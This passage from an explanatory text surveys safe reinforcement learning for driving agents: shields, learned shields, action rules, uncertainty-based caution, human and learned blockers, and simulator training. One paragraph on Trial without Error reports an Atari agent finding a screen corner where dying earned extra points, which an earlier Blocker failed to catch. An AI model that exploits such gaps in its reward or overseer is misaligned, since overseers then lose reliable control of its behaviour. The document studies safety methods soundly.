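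*Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a simpler rule for a highway agent that can accelerate, brake, change lanes or do nothing. Its shield enforces a gap of 20 metres. A car braking at 9 m/s² can stop within that distance from about 19 m/s (68 km/h), so the fixed gap would be too short at higher speeds if the car ahead were stationary.

The braking-distance test depends on its assumptions in the same way. On a wet road that halves the braking force, the stopping distance at 10 m/s doubles from 5.6 to 11.1 metres. A half-second delay, like the one Hafidi and colleagues simulated for drowsy drivers, adds another five metres. The formula also leaves out vehicles that cut in from another lane. But it treats the car ahead as stationary, which makes the test stricter than necessary when that car is moving.

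#### What the agent does not learn

A shielded agent never sees the outcome of a blocked action. If the shield blocks acceleration in state B from the first section, the false estimate of 4 stays uncorrected and spreads to state A, as it did with recordings of a driver who never accelerates in B. Restricting the maximum in the Bellman target to allowed actions stops the spread but does not correct the estimate in B. If the designer then switches the shield off, the car accelerates in B and crashes.

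With a post-posed shield, the agent can at least learn about the action it tried to take, and Alshiekh and colleagues describe two ways to do this. The agent can record a penalty for the blocked action, which lowers that action's value without a crash. Or it can credit the blocked action with the reward that followed the replacement, and so learn that choosing to accelerate in B is as good as braking. They advise keeping the shield on after training in both cases, because even the penalty does not guarantee that the final policy avoids unsafe actions.

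The agent also gets no practice in states beyond the shield's boundary, so if a wet road carries the car into one, the agent has only extrapolated Q-values to act on. The agent can still learn to keep a comfortable distance, since the shield allows a gap of 8 metres at 10 m/s, while Hafidi and colleagues' reward favoured about 20 metres.

Lim, Jeong and Lee (2026), in *Safe-Support Q-Learning*, start from the same difficulty. They collect experience with a random but safe behaviour policy π_b, built from an existing controller or from safe recordings, and keep the learned policy close to it. With discrete actions, the result has the form

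$$\pi(a\mid s)\ \propto\ \pi_b(a\mid s)\,e^{Q(s,a)/\lambda}$$

where λ sets how closely the agent follows the safe policy. An action that π_b never takes keeps a probability of zero, however high its Q-value. The false estimate of 4 in B would then do no harm if the safe policy never accelerates there. The method assumes that π_b really is safe, and Lim and colleagues accept a small probability of unsafe states in practice. A safe policy that hardly ever accelerated from rest would also pass on its reluctance to the agent.

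### Shields that learn from data

A designer often doesn't know the braking force or the road well enough to write the rule in advance. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) uses recorded transitions to estimate where the agent can remain safe and which actions keep it there. The test was a modified mountain car task. The agent could thrust left, thrust right or apply no thrust, and leaving a set range of positions and speeds counted as unsafe. Each version ran with 30 random seeds for 4,000 training steps.

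| Agent | Runs without an unsafe step | Runs that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 9 of 30 | 23 of 30 |
| DQN with shield | 30 of 30 | 28 of 30 |
| Sarsa | 9 of 30 | 23 of 30 |
| Sarsa with shield | 30 of 30 | 20 of 30 |

The improvement in safety is far too large to be due to chance, but the differences in reaching the goal could be. The suggested explanation for the lower Sarsa figure is that a cautious shield blocks some of the vigorous moves the mountain car needs to build momentum. The same problem could still arise in any task with an essential action. The method also assumes that a small safe region is known at the start.

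*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that requires less prior information. It is given the states that can follow each action, but not how likely each one is. It estimates these probabilities while a tabular Q-learning agent explores, and recomputes the shield every 1,000 episodes. The shield allows an action if the agent can then stay safe for the next 100 steps with at least 95 percent probability. If no action qualifies, it allows the safest action and those nearly as safe.

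In most of five simulated tasks, agents with the adaptive shield committed about as many violations during training as agents with a shield computed from the true probabilities. An agent without a shield was generally less safe, even with a strong penalty for violations. In one task, the agent earns rewards at checkpoints near a gravity well and must not fall in. The table shows how the final policy's results, averaged over 100 runs, depended on how many steps the shield looked ahead.

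| Shield | Reward | Episodes with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.35 | 99.2% |
| 6 steps ahead | 24.61 | 47.1% |
| 25 steps ahead | 22.16 | 21.5% |
| 100 steps ahead | 8.27 | 4.0% |
| 200 steps ahead | 1.24 | 1.5% |

A short lookahead does not account for risks further ahead. In another task, the agent chose between a safe road and a more rewarding one with a risk at every step. With a lookahead of 75 steps or fewer, it took the risky road, and 40.1 percent of episodes ended in a violation. With a lookahead of 100 steps, it always took the safe road.

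A shield that learns cannot at first distinguish dangerous actions from unfamiliar ones, so it may block both and never collect the data that would show the difference. In a car, for example, it might block acceleration because it lacks data about driving. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let random actions bypass the shield. When they restricted random actions as well, the agent missed better routes in two of the tasks.

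They used a constant ε of 0.05, so only a few actions bypassed the shield. In a guided phase with ε = 1, every action would be random and the shield would never act. A designer who combines a learned shield with biased exploration should therefore apply the shield to the biased draws too, and give it enough data beforehand to recognise that setting off on an empty road is safe.

### Restricting the action set by rule

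A rule can also remove actions that make no sense in the current situation, without checking whether the rest are safe. *Simulated Autonomous Driving in a Realistic Driving Environment using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Klose and Mester, 2018) trained a DQN agent on a simulation of a small German town's road network. The agent chose from 2,000 combinations of 20 throttle or brake settings and 100 steering angles. A *finite-state machine*, a program that switches between a few fixed modes, picked an open direction and limited the agent to a fifth of the steering angles. At a junction, the state machine kept the same direction until the car had passed, because switching back and forth often made a collision unavoidable.

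The rule never restricted throttle or braking, but random actions came only from the settings with positive throttle, so that the agent would explore driving instead of standing still. This is a stronger bias towards acceleration than Hafidi and colleagues' 80 percent, and it lasted much longer. Every action was random for the first 100,000 steps, so the car never braked during that phase. After that, ε was multiplied by 0.99999 at each step, reaching 0.5 about 69,000 steps later.

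The reward also did little to favour driving over standing still. A car standing in the middle of its lane lost about 0.97 points per step, or roughly 19 in total at the discount factor of 0.95, while the penalty for a collision was 20 points. After about five million steps, the agent drove with almost no collisions and slowed down before tight bends.

Klose and Mester showed that a DQN agent can learn to brake after a long phase in which its random actions only accelerate. They did not count training collisions or train an agent with all 2,000 actions, so their result does not show how many collisions the steering rule prevented. The rule also depends on sensors that can find the open road, and a car going too fast can hit the kerb even when it steers in the right direction.

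### Driving slowly until the prediction is reliable

Instead of preventing collisions, a designer can make them harmless. Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues (2017), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance*, trained neural networks to predict from a camera image whether a planned movement would end in a collision. They trained several networks on different samples of the data. Where the networks disagreed, the program treated a collision as more likely. A planner then chose movements by weighing progress against a collision cost,

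$$\text{cost} = \lambda\, v^2\, L(m + k\sigma)$$

Here v is the speed, m the networks' average output, σ their disagreement and k the degree of caution. The function L converts the sum into a probability. With m = −2 and no disagreement, the predicted risk is 12 percent. With σ = 2 and k = 1, it rises to 50 percent, and the vehicle must drive at about half the speed to keep the collision cost the same.

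In simulation, a quadrotor that took the disagreement into account crashed at lower speeds during training. Adding small fixed amounts of caution everywhere brought no improvement, and adding a large amount made the quadrotor too slow. Raising the penalty for collisions did not make training safer either.

The physical tests were small. A quadrotor learned to fly around one obstacle. A pilot took over when a crash was imminent, and the program recorded each takeover as a collision. The cautious version had substantially fewer collisions, especially at high speed, but ended up flying more slowly than the task required. A one-tenth-scale model car was allowed to hit things. Its cautious version had 13 percent fewer crashes above 0.6 m/s, and in the end it completed nearly 70 percent of its runs without a collision, about the same as the version without caution. Each version of the car was trained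 only twice, so the 13 percent difference could easily be chance.

The method assumes that slow collisions do no damage, which is true of a model car but not of a car among pedestrians. It also needs good uncertainty estimates. The vehicle crashes at speed if they are too optimistic and stays slow permanently if they are too pessimistic. Kahn and colleagues think this may explain the real quadrotor's performance.

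Their planner is not a DQN, but a DQN agent could use the same idea. The earlier section on exploration distributions described a bias that applies only below a chosen speed. If a speed limit rises as the agent's collision rate falls, the car can practise setting off from the first episode while its early crashes happen at low speed.

### A person who blocks dangerous actions

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) had a person watch an agent play Atari games for about four hours and replace every action that would have led to a defined catastrophe. They then trained a neural network, the *Blocker*, to imitate the person's decisions and take over from them. The agent received a penalty for each blocked action.

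Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each of three games. When the person and then the Blocker oversaw them, there were none in *Pong* or *Space Invaders*, where the agent was a double DQN. In *Road Runner*, the rate fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 deaths per frame. An earlier version of the Blocker had failed in that game after 16 million frames, when the agent found a corner of the screen where dying earned extra points and the Blocker did not detect the danger.

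Saunders and colleagues also trained agents that received the penalties but could still cause catastrophes. These agents never stopped causing catastrophes, in *Pong* because of forgetting. The results support keeping a blocker on permanently, as Alshiekh and colleagues recommend for shields.

The main cost is the person's time:

$$C = t \times \rho \times N$$

where t is the time to judge one observation, N the number of dangerous examples the Blocker needs, and ρ the number of observations per dangerous one. In *Pong*, 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120 comes to about four and a half hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid the danger, ρ was around 100,000, and collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days.

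Biased exploration could be useful even if a person stopped every collision, because the Blocker would learn from the attempts. Saunders and colleagues suggest that agents which run into many catastrophes early would reduce the person's workload. In Hafidi and colleagues' task, the guided car would attempt a collision about every 120 steps, so collecting 120 examples at 0.8 seconds per step would take a little over three hours. A uniformly random car would take far longer because it mostly stood still.

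A person probably could not do this in a moving car. In the Atari experiments, the researchers slowed the games down and chose catastrophes that a last-moment correction could prevent. At 10 m/s, the braking-distance shield stops a car from accelerating when the gap is 8 metres, which the car would cover in 0.8 seconds. The overseer would have to judge the danger well before that point.

Robotics researchers have since tried to automate more of the operator's work. *UniIntervene++* (2026) observes that most current methods still rely on the operator to watch the robot, and to decide when to step in and which correction to make. In its own method, a second learning agent makes both of these decisions and hands control back afterward, though a person can still take over if needed.

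### Training in a simulator first

A designer can also let the agent crash in a simulator before moving it to a physical vehicle. The guided phase then does no physical harm, and all 105 of the biased agent's collisions in the invented example would be virtual.

*Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026) compares agents that train inside a learned simulator with one that trains directly in the task environment. In a driving task where grass counted as unsafe, the direct agent spent about 50,000 steps on grass before reaching its best performance. The simulator-trained agents spent none during training because they did not act in the task environment. That environment was also a simulation, so the comparison does not test transfer to a physical vehicle. A learned simulator also needs recordings of the situations it is meant to reproduce,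 and someone has to collect those safely.

The transfer works only as well as the simulator matches reality. Saunders and colleagues consider accurate simulation of people infeasible for many tasks, and mistakes do the most harm in tasks that involve people. If simulated pedestrians never hesitate halfway across the road, training with them cannot prepare the agent for a real pedestrian who does. Errors in the simulated brakes are easier to find, because engineers can measure the real car's stopping distance before the agent drives it.

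If the agent keeps learning after the transfer, the designer also has to lower ε before the first physical drive. At ten decisions per second, even ε = 0.01 produces a random action every ten seconds on average. With the 80 percent bias still in place, four out of five of these actions would be full throttle. The bias is no longer needed once the car reliably sets off by itself, so the designer can remove it in the simulator and use a shield to block unsafe actions among the remaining random ones.
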